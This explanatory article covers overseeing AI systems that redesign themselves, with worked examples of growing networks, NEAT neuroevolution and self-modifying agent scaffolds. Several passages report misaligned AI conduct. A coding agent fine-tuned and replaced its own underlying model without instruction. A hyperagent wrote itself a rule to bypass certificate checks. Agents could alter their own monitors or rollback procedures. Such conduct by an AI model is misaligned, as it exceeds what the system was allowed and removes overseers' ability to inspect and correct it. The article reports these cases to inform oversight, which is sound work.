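# Overseeing AI systems that redesign their own architectures

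## What does it mean for an AI system to redesign its own architecture?

In a self-redesigning AI system, an automated process changes the system's architecture, or structure, during training or deployment, without a person choosing each change. In a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, the architecture consists of the units, the layers and the connections between them. In a software agent, which uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, it is the program around the model.

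The idea is decades old. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) traces it through NEAT, a 2002 method that evolves networks by expanding their structure, and through the architecture search of 2017, in which one program learned to propose designs for another. Newer systems use language models to propose the changes. Some agents now rewrite their own code. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an AI agent that alters a network during the network's training run.

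A safety test examines one version of a system, and the result is useful because people then use that same version. If the system redesigns its own architecture after the test, the people who check it have to work out how much of the result still applies.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a network that helps run a greenhouse receives two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how dry the soil is and one for how hot the air is, and returns a score for how much water to give. Two neurons, A and B, sit between the inputs and the output. Each neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

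Suppose A computes 1.0 × dryness + 0.5 × heat, B computes −1.0 × dryness + 1.0 × heat, and the final output is 0.8 × A − 0.6 × B. With dryness at 0.6 and heat at 0.4, A gives 0.8. B's sum is −0.2, and because that is negative, B gives 0. The final output is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0 = 0.64.

Training adjusts the weights using examples. If the gardener's records give 1.0 as the right answer for that day, the output is 0.36 too low, and the training algorithm calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. With squared error and a step size of 0.1, the weight between A and the output becomes 0.8 + 0.1 × 2 × 0.36 × 0.8, or about 0.86. That change alone raises the output to about 0.69. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same process at full scale, with algorithms adjusting the strength of the connections whenever the model makes mistakes.

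Training does not change the architecture, and the network still has six weights afterward. Adding a neuron C, connected to both inputs and to the output, would change the architecture and bring the total to nine weights. A second layer of neurons or a different rule for negative sums would also change the architecture.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) uses "architecture" narrowly, to mean the exact connections and operations that, together with the trained weights, turn inputs into outputs. It defines a model as the weights plus the architecture in this sense. Engineers also use "architecture" for a whole family of designs, such as the transformer behind most language models. A network can grow from two neurons to three, or from a billion to two billion, and still belong to the same family.

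### The program around the model

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make it an agent, engineers surround it with a scaffold, also called a harness, which consists of the code, prompts, tools and control flow that let it act. The model itself is a foundation model, a large pretrained model on which people build other systems. Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold.

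*SIA* (2026) presents a system that updates both halves of that pair. It lists what a scaffold contains in practice: a fixed text that precedes every call to the model, Python code that routes the model's requests to files or to a code runner, and more code that extracts the final answer from the reply. Sun and colleagues treat the components around a model as part of the wider AI system, but not as part of the model. So we learn little about an agent from a claim that "the model" passed a test unless we also know which scaffold it ran in.

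### Propose, score, keep or discard

The methods share a loop, whether the target is a network or a scaffold. A program proposes a change, an evaluator scores the changed version, and a rule keeps the change or discards it. The evaluator is the code, data and procedure that produce this score. For the greenhouse network, the program might propose adding neuron C, the evaluator might measure the error on 200 days of records, and the rule might keep C if the error falls by at least one per cent.

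*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds an initial diagnosis stage. Its example is a coding agent that keeps submitting patches without testing them. The agent identifies the habit, drafts a new prompt that requires tests before submission, tries the prompt on held-out coding tasks, and keeps it if it meets the acceptance criteria. The model's weights don't change.

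A good score shows that a change helps on the evaluator's tasks, but not that anyone should adopt it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the selection step two separate inputs, an estimate of usefulness and a condition for authorisation. Plain architecture search uses only the score. If the score is a poor measure of what the designers wanted, a better search makes the problem worse. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) argues that it can speed up gains in measured performance without producing the desired behaviour. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that if the evaluator changes along with the system, a change in the score may come from either one.

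### What changes, when, and who decides

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts its field by what evolves, when, how and where. Three questions matter most for oversight.

An AI system that redesigns its own architecture may change its neurons, its types of layer, its scaffold code, or the change procedure itself. Changing the procedure is the least intuitive of these. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, a fixed, handwritten step uses past results to produce the instruction for the next modification. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moves the change procedure into the program that the agent can edit, so that the agent can alter how it generates later changes. The experiments still kept the foundation model frozen and the evaluation protocol fixed. A deeper change would let a system revise the criterion by which it judges its own revisions.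 *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) finds no uncontroversial current example of that.

An AI system can change its architecture during a training run, between models as a search program trains one candidate after another, or during deployment while it does real work. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) presents an agent that starts with little more than a command line and writes its own tools as it repairs software. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) distinguishes this kind of adaptation for the current task from lasting changes that later agents inherit. A tool written during a task goes into use before anyone can inspect it, while inherited changes leave time for inspection but accumulate.

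One party can propose a change to an AI system while another decides whether to keep it. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), the agent writes an update to its own rules, but an external program decides whether the update stays. The program keeps an update only if it improves results on the target problem and causes no loss on a set of protected cases.

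| Example | What changes | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing network | Neurons and layers | During training | A rule that engineers wrote in advance |
| Architecture search | Layer types and connections | Between models | A search program proposes, the score selects |
| doubleAI's agent | Architecture, and also data, objective and update rule | During training | An AI agent |
| *Live-SWE-agent* | Scaffold code (new tools) | During deployment | The agent itself |
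| Hyperagents (Zhang and colleagues) | Scaffold code and the change procedure | Between versions | The agent proposes, fixed scoring and selection rules choose which versions to build on |

Koch argues that whether a system redesigns itself depends on where one draws its boundary. When an outside search program alters a network, the network does not modify itself, but the larger system containing both does. The wider boundary is more useful for oversight, because an inspector faces a structure that no person picked whether the network or an outside program made the change. The narrower boundary matters for access, because a network inside an architecture search cannot reach the code that scores it, while an agent that edits files may be able to.

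### Cases near the boundary

**Fine-tuning**, in which developers train a finished model further on new data, normally changes weights but not structure, so it falls outside the definition. A popular variant called LoRA is a less clear case because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, which Sun and colleagues count as part of the model. This adds structure, but an engineer chooses the addition. The definition also excludes some events that an overseer would want to know about. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent on a routine maintenance task fine-tuned and replaced the model that powered future instances of itself, without any instruction to do so.

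**Pruning** removes parts of a network that contribute little. Deleting neuron B from the greenhouse network changes the architecture, but setting one of B's weights to zero does not, because the connection remains and later training can make the weight nonzero again. Pruning counts as self-redesign when a program removes whole neurons or layers during training and chooses them without human approval. An engineer who has a finished model pruned once and then tests the result is doing ordinary engineering, even if software selected the neurons.

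Some models **activate different parts for different inputs**. The greenhouse network does this in a small way, since B contributed nothing on the day in the example. Large "mixture-of-experts" models are designed to do it, with a routing component that sends each piece of text to a few specialised blocks. Sun and colleagues treat all the blocks and the router as one model because they work together to produce one result. Using a different route for each input is not a redesign, because the set of possible routes stays the same.

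The hardest case to classify is an agent that only adds notes to its memory. An agent that saves the note "this client prefers short emails" will behave differently tomorrow with the same weights and the same code. Surveys classify memory differently. Ren and colleagues include it in the scaffold, while *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists memory, skills and tools as "assets" and reserves "architecture" for the harness, the workflow and the arrangement of several agents. A workable distinction is between what the agent stores and the code it runs. Adding a note is not a redesign, but rewriting the code that selects and loads the notes is. Changing a tool is also a redesign, since tools are code that the agent runs.

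That distinction applies only while notes serve as information. Chen and colleagues observe that the same content may be benign as temporary context but critical once it becomes a workflow rule. If the scaffold loads a saved note such as "skip the tests" before every task as a standing instruction, the agent has in effect edited its own prompt, which is part of the scaffold.

If a human engineer reads an AI's proposed change, understands it and accepts it, a person has chosen the change, and the case falls outside the definition even if the AI wrote every line. But if the engineer accepts 300 proposals in an afternoon because each one raised the score, the case belongs with the automated ones. Although a person approved each change, the score determined which changes were adopted.

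### What oversight consists of

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Overseers of a self-redesigning system can test it, inspect its internals, monitor its behaviour and approve its changes. All four methods normally depend on the system staying the same between inspection and use.

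*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) calls behavioural testing "time-local" because it certifies the current system on a finite set of cases. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and this is a problem even when the system does not change. Changing the scaffold adds to the doubt. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites an evaluation on 750 tasks for embodied agents, such as robots, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) adds that a robot that partly chooses its own tasks may score well on a fixed benchmark because it avoids the situations in which it would fail.

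**Inspecting internals** means working out what the parts of a model do, which is the aim of interpretability research. A researcher who studies the greenhouse network would find that B becomes active when the heat reading exceeds the dryness reading, and might label it a detector of hot, moist days. If neuron C is then added and training resumes, C may take over part of B's role, and B may shift to some other function. The label would then be wrong, and nothing would have alerted the researcher.

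**Monitoring** compares a running system with a standard, such as a preset performance threshold. People usually set such thresholds after watching an earlier version. When an agent writes itself a new tool, it may act through a channel that the monitor does not record. Fewer alarms could then mean that the agent is behaving more safely or that the monitor is missing some of its actions. The agent may also be able to change the monitor itself. Pu and colleagues warn that if a system can modify its own auditing or rollback procedures, later revisions may undermine oversight.

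When reviewers approve an AI system, they approve a particular version of it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions underlie most standards and regulation in this area according to Sun and colleagues, says that a model's parameters "usually remain fixed after deployment". A reviewer can't assume this of a system that redesigns itself, and one accepted change can affect later versions and unrelated tasks. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno planted tasks with self-signed security certificates in a hyperagent's benchmark. The agent added a standing instruction to bypass the check that confirms a program has reached the right website. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks outside the benchmark, even after further evolution on a benchmark without the planted tasks.

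## How do networks add neurons and layers while they train?

A growing network starts with few neurons or layers and gains more during training. Much of the literature traces the idea to cascade-correlation, an algorithm that Fahlman and Lebiere, in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* (1990), designed to make training faster. In ordinary training all the weights change at once, so each hidden unit (a neuron between the inputs and the outputs) has to adapt to other units that are still changing themselves. Fahlman and Lebiere called this the moving target problem and avoided it by training one hidden unit at a time:

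1. Connect every input directly to every output, with no hidden units, and train these connections until the error stops falling.
2. If the error is still too large, create a candidate unit that receives all the inputs and the values of all earlier hidden units. Leave its own output disconnected.
3. Adjust the candidate's incoming weights until its value rises and falls with the remaining error as closely as possible.
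4. Connect the candidate to the outputs, freeze its incoming weights for good, and retrain all the output weights. Then return to step 2.

The score in step 3 is S = Σₒ |Σₚ (Vₚ − V̄)(Eₚₒ − Ēₒ)|. Here Vₚ is the candidate's value on training example p, Eₚₒ is the error at output o on that example, and the bars mark averages. The formula ignores the sign of the match because the output weight can later be positive or negative. Fahlman and Lebiere trained eight candidates from different random weights and installed the one with the highest score.

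The main test was the two-spirals problem, in which a network has to separate 194 points on two interlocking spirals. All 100 runs succeeded, after 1,700 passes through the data on average, and the finished networks had 12 to 19 hidden units. Standard training of a fixed network with 15 hidden units had taken 20,000 passes. Computation fell even more, from 1.1 billion multiply-and-add steps to about 19 million, partly because much of the training took place while the network was small.

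*Automated Architecture Design for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) cites a 1997 study by Prechelt, who found that stacking the new units in a cascade was sometimes better and sometimes worse than putting them all in one hidden layer, and usually made no significant difference. Freezing helped anyone inspecting the network, because a unit kept detecting the same pattern as when the algorithm installed it, but most later methods let the old weights keep changing.

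### Adding structure without changing the output

A growth algorithm has to specify when to add neurons, where, how many, and what weights they start with. Badly chosen starting weights can damage a network that already works. Function-preserving growth avoids this by adding structure without changing the network's outputs at the moment of the addition. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, write the condition as f(x; θ) = g(x; θ′) for every input x, where f is the old network with weights θ and g is the larger one with weights θ′.

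Suppose a network has one input and two ReLU units, which turn negative sums into zero as the greenhouse neurons did. The input weights are 2 and −1, and the output weights are 0.5 and 1. For an input of 1, the first unit gives 2 and the second gives 0, so the network's output is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 1.0. If we add a third unit with input weight 3 and output weight 0, it gives 3, but that 3 is multiplied by 0, so the network's output is still 1.0.

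Suppose the right answer is 2 and the loss, which training reduces, is half the squared error. The gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with a weight, is (1.0 − 2) × 3 = −3 for the new output weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on that weight alone raises it from 0 to 0.3, and the output moves to 1.0 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9.

At the moment of growth, the network gives exactly the same outputs as before, so a test run then would not reveal how it behaves one training step later. Ordinary training also changes outputs, and the same step on the two old output weights would have moved the output to 1.4. But the new unit lets training change the network in a way it could not before, and the effects on other inputs are uneven. For an input of 2, the step on the new weight moves the output from 2.0 to 3.8. For an input of −1, the output stays at 1.0 because the new unit gives zero there,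 so a tester who tried only negative inputs would miss the change.

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens preserve the network's function by copying existing neurons. To widen a layer, they duplicate a neuron's incoming weights and divide its outgoing weights by the number of copies. In the example, the first unit would become two units with input weight 2 and output weight 0.25, and together they would still contribute 1.0. Identical copies can keep receiving identical updates, so the method usually adds a little random noise, which immediately changes the output slightly. To deepen a network, they insert a layer that passes its input through unchanged. This works with ReLU units, because a second ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, but fails with some other activation functions.

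They tested both operations on Inception networks, which classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. In the widening experiment, they first trained a network with about 30 per cent of the usual weights in most layers, then expanded it to standard size. The expanded network reached its final accuracy after about 3 million training steps. A standard network with random starting weights needed roughly 2 million more steps to reach the same accuracy.

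Starting new neurons with outgoing weights of zero does not always work. *Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning* (de Lambilly and Duffner, 2026) describes a method that penalises every active connection and prunes those that contribute too little. The new neurons added to the penalty before they had become useful, so pruning removed them all. De Lambilly and Duffner switched to random outgoing weights, even though this abruptly disturbed the network at each growth phase. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their grown networks reached 92.2 per cent accuracy with about 158,000 weights, compared with 91.6 per cent and about 697,000 weights for the best comparable version without growth.

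### Starting weights that learn quickly

Copying leaves open which neuron to copy. Liu, Wu and Wang (2019), in *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures*, wait until ordinary training can reduce the loss no further. They then replace a neuron with two half-strength copies whose weights are θ + εv and θ − εv, where ε is a small number and v a direction. The first-order effects of the two shifts cancel, so the result depends on curvature, which they summarise for each neuron in a "splitting matrix":

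S(θ) = E[Φ′(σ(θ, x)) ∇²σ(θ, x)]

Here σ is the neuron's output, Φ′ is the rate at which the loss changes with that output, ∇² takes second derivatives with respect to the neuron's weights, and E averages over the data. If the smallest eigenvalue λ of this matrix is negative, splitting the neuron along the matching eigenvector reduces the loss by about ε²|λ|/2. If λ is positive, no small split of that neuron helps. The algorithm splits the neurons with the most negative λ, whichever layer they are in.

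Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2022), in *GradMax*, add new neurons instead of splitting old ones, and set the incoming weights to zero. The output again stays the same, which leaves the outgoing weights W free. GradMax picks W to make the gradient on the incoming weights as large as possible:

maximise ‖Wᵀ E[(∂L/∂z) hᵀ]‖², subject to ‖W‖ ≤ c

L is the loss, h holds the values that enter the new neurons, z holds the weighted sums in the layer after them, and c limits the size of W. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, gives the answer directly. The method seeks a larger gradient because this should reduce the loss more over the following steps. This makes testing awkward, because the method leaves the output unchanged when the network grows but is meant to produce rapid change right afterwards.

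On ImageNet, Evci and colleagues grew a MobileNet, a compact image network, from a quarter of its full width. It reached 68.6 per cent accuracy with their method of setting the new weights, compared with 66.9 when the new weights were random and 70.8 for a full-size network trained from the start.

TINY, a method from Verbockhaven, Rudkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Growing Tiny Networks*, gives up exact function preservation and looks for what a layer is missing. For each training example, the usual training calculations yield v_goal, the change in the layer's weighted sums that would reduce the loss fastest. Two examples may need opposite corrections even though the existing neurons respond to both in the same way, and then no change to the layer's weights can satisfy both. Verbockhaven and colleagues call the shortfall an expressivity bottleneck and define it as:

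Ψ = min (1/n) Σᵢ ‖v(xᵢ) − v_goal(xᵢ)‖²

The minimum runs over all small weight changes, v(xᵢ) is the change they produce on example i, and n is the number of examples. TINY first finds the best update of the layer's existing weights, then computes new neurons to fit what remains. A singular value decomposition ranks the candidates, and adding the top K lowers Ψ by λ₁² + … + λ_K², where the λs are the singular values. These values therefore indicate how many neurons are worth adding. The algorithm scales the new neurons down before inserting them, so the output changes immediately but only slightly, in a direction that should reduce the loss.

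Verbockhaven and colleagues compared TINY with their own implementation of GradMax on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Both methods grew a ResNet-18, a common image network, to its standard size, training for one pass through the data between additions. After further training, networks that started at 1/64 of the usual width reached 68.7 per cent accuracy with TINY and 58.4 per cent with GradMax. Networks that started at a quarter of the width reached 70.9 per cent with TINY and 69.0 per cent with GradMax, both below the 72.8 per cent of a ResNet-18 trained normally.

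### When to grow, and when to refuse

Cascade-correlation and neuron splitting both wait until training stalls before growing the network. However, the online survey *When to grow?* reports that waiting for full convergence harms performance when adding a new layer, and that growing at regular intervals works better. One explanation is that fully trained weights are a poor starting point for the larger network. The survey notes, however, that much of this evidence comes from residual networks, whose shortcut connections may make them unusually tolerant of added layers.

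An overseer testing a network that grows on a fixed schedule knows in advance at which steps its structure will change. If growth instead depends on a signal from training, such as the loss levelling off, the overseer has to watch for that signal.

An algorithm can also skip opportunities to add neurons. Mounir, Douka and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Architecture Growth*, applied a version of TINY to networks that decode imagined movements from EEG, electrical recordings of brain activity. At each opportunity, their algorithm tried the new neurons at several strengths, including zero, and skipped the addition if zero gave the lowest loss. Across twelve datasets, it skipped 75 per cent of opportunities in one network design, which scored 2.9 points higher than the standard version when trained and tested within a session, with 57 per cent as many parameters. In a second design, it skipped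 3.5 per cent of opportunities, the network grew to full width in most runs, and the score changed by at most 1.2 points. A third design scored lower than its reference network, but the two differed too much for a fair comparison.

The 2.9 points are an average over 324 people, and a typical network varied by 4.4 points from one random start to another. Growth also lengthened training from 14 to 22 seconds per run. In a comparison more informative for oversight, Mounir and colleagues measured the loss on held-out data one epoch (a full pass through the training data) before and after each growth step, and the differences centred on zero. They conclude that any effect of growth must come through the training that follows.

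### ROOTS: using past training to decide where to grow

GradMax and TINY estimate a new neuron's value when it is added. Jin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ROOTS*, argue that such estimates are unreliable because a new neuron's weights change rapidly in its first training steps. ROOTS instead measures how much the existing neurons in each block have contributed to reducing the loss, and adds more neurons to blocks where that contribution was high.

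For a block's weights P and the remaining weights R, the credit is:

D = ½ (a_P − (C_PR / C_RR) a_R)² / (C_PP − C_PR² / C_RR)

The terms a_P and a_R are the squared lengths of the gradients on the two groups of weights. The C terms measure how sharply the loss curves along those gradients, for each group separately and for the two together. D estimates how much further the loss falls when both P and R move than with the best step that moves R alone. Everything in the formula comes from gradients that training already computes.

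Each growth step adds neurons to the block with the highest value of k × D / m. D is the block's credit, m is the number of channels it already has (channels are the neurons of an image network), and k is the number of channels it has room to add within that step's computing budget. Suppose one block has 4 channels, a credit of 0.8 and room for 3 more, while another has 10 channels, a credit of 1.0 and room for 8 more. The scores are 0.6 and 0.8, so the second block grows. The rule assumes that new channels become as useful as old ones and that eight channels bring eight times the benefit of one, which surely overestimates the benefit of adding channels.

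Jin and colleagues tested ROOTS with VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The networks grew once per epoch for 100 epochs, then trained for another 100 at a fixed size. Each new channel started with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, like the third unit in the worked example. Because the outgoing weights were zero, comparing a network's outputs just before and just after any of its 100 growth steps would have shown no difference.

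The baselines included the standard fixed network, growth in random blocks under the same budget, and NAGN, which searches for large gradients. They also included the method from *Energy-Aware Neural Architecture Optimization with Fast Splitting Steepest Descent* (2019), a form of neuron splitting that needs less computation. Jin and colleagues also reset the weights of each final architecture and retrained it from scratch, to separate the value of the architecture from that of growing it. The table gives the Tiny-ImageNet accuracies in per cent.

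| Method | Grown network | Same architecture, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18, not grown | 66.2 | n/a |
| Random blocks | 66.4 | 66.1 |
| NAGN | 64.1 | 63.1 |
| Energy-aware splitting | 62.6 | 59.0 |
| ROOTS without curvature | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| ROOTS | 67.4 | 67.1 |

Most of the improvement over the standard network remains after retraining, so it comes mainly from the architecture ROOTS produced. The improvement is modest, about one point over random growth. The version without curvature was as accurate but needed significantly more parameters and produced very uneven layers. Jin and colleagues report that the grown networks were slightly behind the retrained ones, except on Tiny-ImageNet, where the grown network was slightly ahead. They also report that the method takes no more compute than one standard training run.

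There may be little more to gain on networks like these. For ResNet-20, Jin and colleagues also tried every combination of power-of-two widths for the three stages that fitted the standard computing budget. The best reached 70.55 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 69.82 per cent for the usual design.

Retraining could also help an overseer by producing a network of similar accuracy whose structure stayed fixed throughout training. However, it requires a second training run, and two networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes.

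### Growth in language models

Language models usually grow in depth, by copying layers. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), models of up to 1.7 billion parameters start with four layers and duplicate four at a time until they reach full depth. Each duplication copies the weights and the optimiser's running averages of past gradients. The copies start out identical but diverge as training continues, as *From Growing to Looping* (2026) explains.

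The saving comes from the early stages, when each step passes through fewer layers. In the first of these papers, the length of a stage is proportional to its depth. A 24-layer model would therefore spend 1/21 of the growth phase at four layers, 2/21 at eight, and so on up to 6/21 at full depth. The average depth is about 17 layers, which saves roughly 28 per cent of the layer computations for the same amount of text. The last part of training, in which the learning rate falls, runs at full depth and saves nothing. *Growing Transformers* (2025) concludes from earlier work that adding depth during training often takes less compute than training the final architecture from scratch. Adding depth may also work better than adding width. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Du and colleagues in which adding depth made training more efficient and gave stronger results.

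Many of these methods change the function the network computes. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) notes that stacking, which places a copy of the whole set of layers on top of the original, changes the output but works well in practice. It also finds that the benefit levels off when the small model has already trained for too long. Trained layers develop differences according to their position. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) finds that stacking disrupts these differences, while duplicating each layer in place preserves them.

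Width growth has reached a similar scale. *SPARKLING* (2026) trained a language model with 2.5 billion parameters, of which 0.5 billion are active at a time, on 200 billion tokens (fragments of words), and doubled the width of some components halfway through. The loss jumped immediately, but the size of the jump did not predict how well the model eventually performed. A jump in loss is therefore no better a guide to later behaviour than the absence of one in function-preserving growth.

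The largest case is Llama-3-Motif. *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025) describes how its developers added layers to the finished 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, then widened it, using a mask that at first cancelled the effect of the new neurons. People chose these expansions, so this was ordinary engineering, not self-redesign. The depth-grown models are closer to self-redesign, but they also follow a plan that engineers fix before training starts, so a tester can know the final architecture from the first day. The growth rules that set a network's widths from its own training signals, such as ROOTS, have so far been demonstrated on much smaller networks for images and EEG.

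## How does evolution build a network's structure?

GradMax, TINY and ROOTS use gradients to determine how a network should grow, whereas neuroevolution relies on random changes and selection. An evolutionary program scores each network in a population with a fitness function, then fills the next generation with randomly altered copies of the high scorers. Because it needs only a score, it suits tasks where nobody can supply the right output at each moment, such as keeping poles upright on a moving cart.

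Early methods usually evolved only the weights, within a structure that a person had chosen. It was unclear whether evolving the structure was also worth the effort. In 1996 Gruau and colleagues solved the hardest pole-balancing task of the time by evolving both. Three years later Gomez and Miikkulainen solved it five times faster with ESP, which kept the structure fixed until it got stuck, then restarted with a random number of hidden neurons. In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002), Stanley and Miikkulainen used NEAT, a method that researchers still use, to make the case for evolving structure.

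### Genes and mutations

A NEAT genome lists a network's parts. Its node genes list the inputs, hidden neurons and output neurons. Each connection gene gives the two nodes it joins, the connection's weight, whether it is on or off, and an innovation number, which records when that connection first appeared in the population.

Most mutations only shift the weights. A structural mutation either joins two unconnected nodes, with a random weight, or splits a connection by putting a new node in the middle. To split a connection, the program switches off the old gene and adds two new ones. The connection into the new node gets a weight of 1, and the connection out of it gets the old weight. In the smaller populations, the chance of adding a node was 3 per cent and of adding a connection 5 per cent.

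Stanley and Miikkulainen chose these weights to keep the initial disturbance small, but adding a node still changes the function the network computes. Each node applies the S-shaped function φ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−4.9x)). Suppose a connection from an input has a weight of 0.5. For an input of 1, it contributes 0.5 before the split and 0.5 × φ(1), or about 0.496, afterwards. For an input of 0, the contribution rises from 0 to 0.5 × φ(0), or 0.25. New structure often lowers a network's score at first, so NEAT needs a way to protect it.

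### Combining two different networks

Many evolutionary methods also combine two parents, an operation called crossover. This is difficult with neural networks because the same solution can take several forms. Suppose two networks have hidden neurons that do the same three jobs, but one genome lists them as A, B, C and the other as C, B, A. A child that takes its first neuron from the second parent and the rest from the first gets C, B, C and loses A. There are n! equivalent orders for n hidden neurons, and networks of different sizes are even harder to match.

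NEAT matches genes by their history. A global counter gives each new connection gene the next innovation number, and children inherit the numbers unchanged. If the same structural mutation happens twice in one generation, both copies get the same number. To cross two networks, the program lines up the genes whose numbers match and picks each one from either parent at random. If only one parent has a gene, the child inherits it only if that parent is the fitter one.

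An inspector can also use the numbers as a partial record of lineage. They show which connections two networks inherited from a common ancestor and the order in which those connections first appeared. The inspector can't tell from a number what a connection does, because two genes with the same number can have very different weights.

### Species and the distance between networks

NEAT protects new structures by dividing the population into species, so that a network competes mainly with similar networks. It measures the distance between two genomes as:

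δ = c₁·E/N + c₂·D/N + c₃·W

E and D count the genes that only one of the two genomes has. A gene is excess (E) if its innovation number lies beyond the other genome's range, and disjoint (D) if it lies within that range. W is the average difference in weight between matching genes, and N is the number of genes in the larger genome. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ set the importance of each term. For populations of 150 networks, Stanley and Miikkulainen used c₁ = c₂ = 1.0 and c₃ = 0.4, with a threshold of 3.0. They also allowed N to be 1 if both genomes have fewer than 20 genes.

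Two small genomes with E = 2, D = 1 and W = 0.4 have a distance of 2 + 1 + 0.16 = 3.16 when N = 1. This is above the threshold, so the networks belong to different species. If the larger genome has ten genes and N = 10, the distance is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.16 = 0.46, and the networks belong to the same species. Structural differences alone could never put two networks in different species in this case, because the genomes contain at most 20 genes between them and the first two terms can't add up to more than 2, which is below the threshold. The choice of N therefore determines whether new structure gets any protection.

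Members of a species also share their fitness. The program divides each network's score by the size of its species, then gives each species offspring in proportion to the sum of these adjusted scores. Suppose 140 networks in an old species score 10 each, and ten networks in a new species score 8 each. The sums are 10 and 8, so the old species gets about 83 of the next 150 networks and the new one gets about 67. The new structure spreads even though it scores lower. This protection ends if a species goes 15 generations without improving its best score, after which it can no longer reproduce.

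### Starting small

Every NEAT population begins with networks that have no hidden nodes, so the search starts with few weights to tune. NEAT then adds structure, and it can add more than a task needs. Stanley and Miikkulainen tested it on XOR, a task in which the output should be 1 only if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One hidden node is enough for this task. All 100 runs succeeded, but the solutions had 2.35 hidden nodes on average, and only 22 runs found the smallest network. Stanley and Miikkulainen argue that the structure NEAT adds is "always justified" because only useful additions survive, but these results show that an inspector can't assume every part of an evolved network is necessary.

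The harder tests involved balancing two poles of different lengths on one cart. When the networks received the speeds of the cart and poles as inputs, NEAT needed 3,600 evaluations on average and ESP 3,800, which is not a significant difference. Without the speeds, NEAT needed 33,184 evaluations, compared with 169,466 for ESP and 840,000 for Gruau's method. NEAT's advantage over ESP came from never having to restart. ESP restarted about four times per solution, and the two progressed at similar rates when restarts were excluded.

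The version without speeds used a fitness function that Gruau and colleagues had designed to stop networks from keeping the poles up by jerking the cart back and forth instead of computing the missing speeds.

### What each component contributes

Stanley and Miikkulainen then removed parts of NEAT and repeated the easier balancing task. The table gives the average number of evaluations in successful runs.

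| Version | Evaluations | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0 of 120 |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0 of 120 |
| Random starting structures | 23,033 | 1 of 20 |
| No species, random starting structures | 25,600 | 5 of 20 |
| No growth, ten hidden nodes from the start | 30,239 | 16 of 20 |

The averages leave out failed runs, which makes the weakest versions look better than they were. The figure for NEAT without growth comes from only four runs. Crossover helped, but NEAT worked without it.

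The evidence that species help is weaker than the table suggests. Stanley and Miikkulainen gave the version without species random starting structures because, they argue, no new structure would survive from a minimal start. It should therefore be compared with the other random-start version. Their averages, 25,600 and 23,033, are close given the standard deviation of 41,704 in the version without species, and the difference between five failures and one in 20 runs is suggestive at best. Stanley and Miikkulainen did not test a version without historical markings, since both crossover and species depend on them.

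Starting small had a much larger effect, but the task suited it, because NEAT's solutions used only zero to four hidden nodes. Starting small might help less on a task that requires a large network.

A single new connection can improve performance abruptly, as happened twice in one run. In generation 21, a mutation in one species connected the sensor for the long pole's angle to a hidden node that had previously received only the cart's position. Networks in that species could now combine the two readings, and their fitness rose sharply. In generation 28, another species gained a connection that let it solve the task after one more generation of weight changes.

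### Genomes that describe a pattern

NEAT needs a gene for every connection, which *TRON* (2026) calls impractical for modern deep networks. An indirect encoding avoids this by having evolution act on a compact rule that generates the network. Stanley and Miikkulainen rejected indirect encoding for NEAT in 2002 because such rules can bias the search unpredictably.

Stanley (2006), in *Exploiting Regularity Without Development*, proposed a rule called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. It is a small network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns a value, such as how dark that point in an image should be. Its nodes use different functions. A bell curve gives the same value on both sides of a centre line, which produces symmetry, while a sine wave produces repetition. Feeding one into the other gives repeated parts that mirror each other. NEAT needs little change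 to evolve CPPNs. It gives each new node a random function and counts differences in function when it compares genomes.

Biological genes also produce large bodies from compact instructions, but through growth in which neighbouring cells affect each other. Stanley's *Compositional pattern producing networks* (2007) showed that a CPPN can produce similar patterns while computing every point independently.

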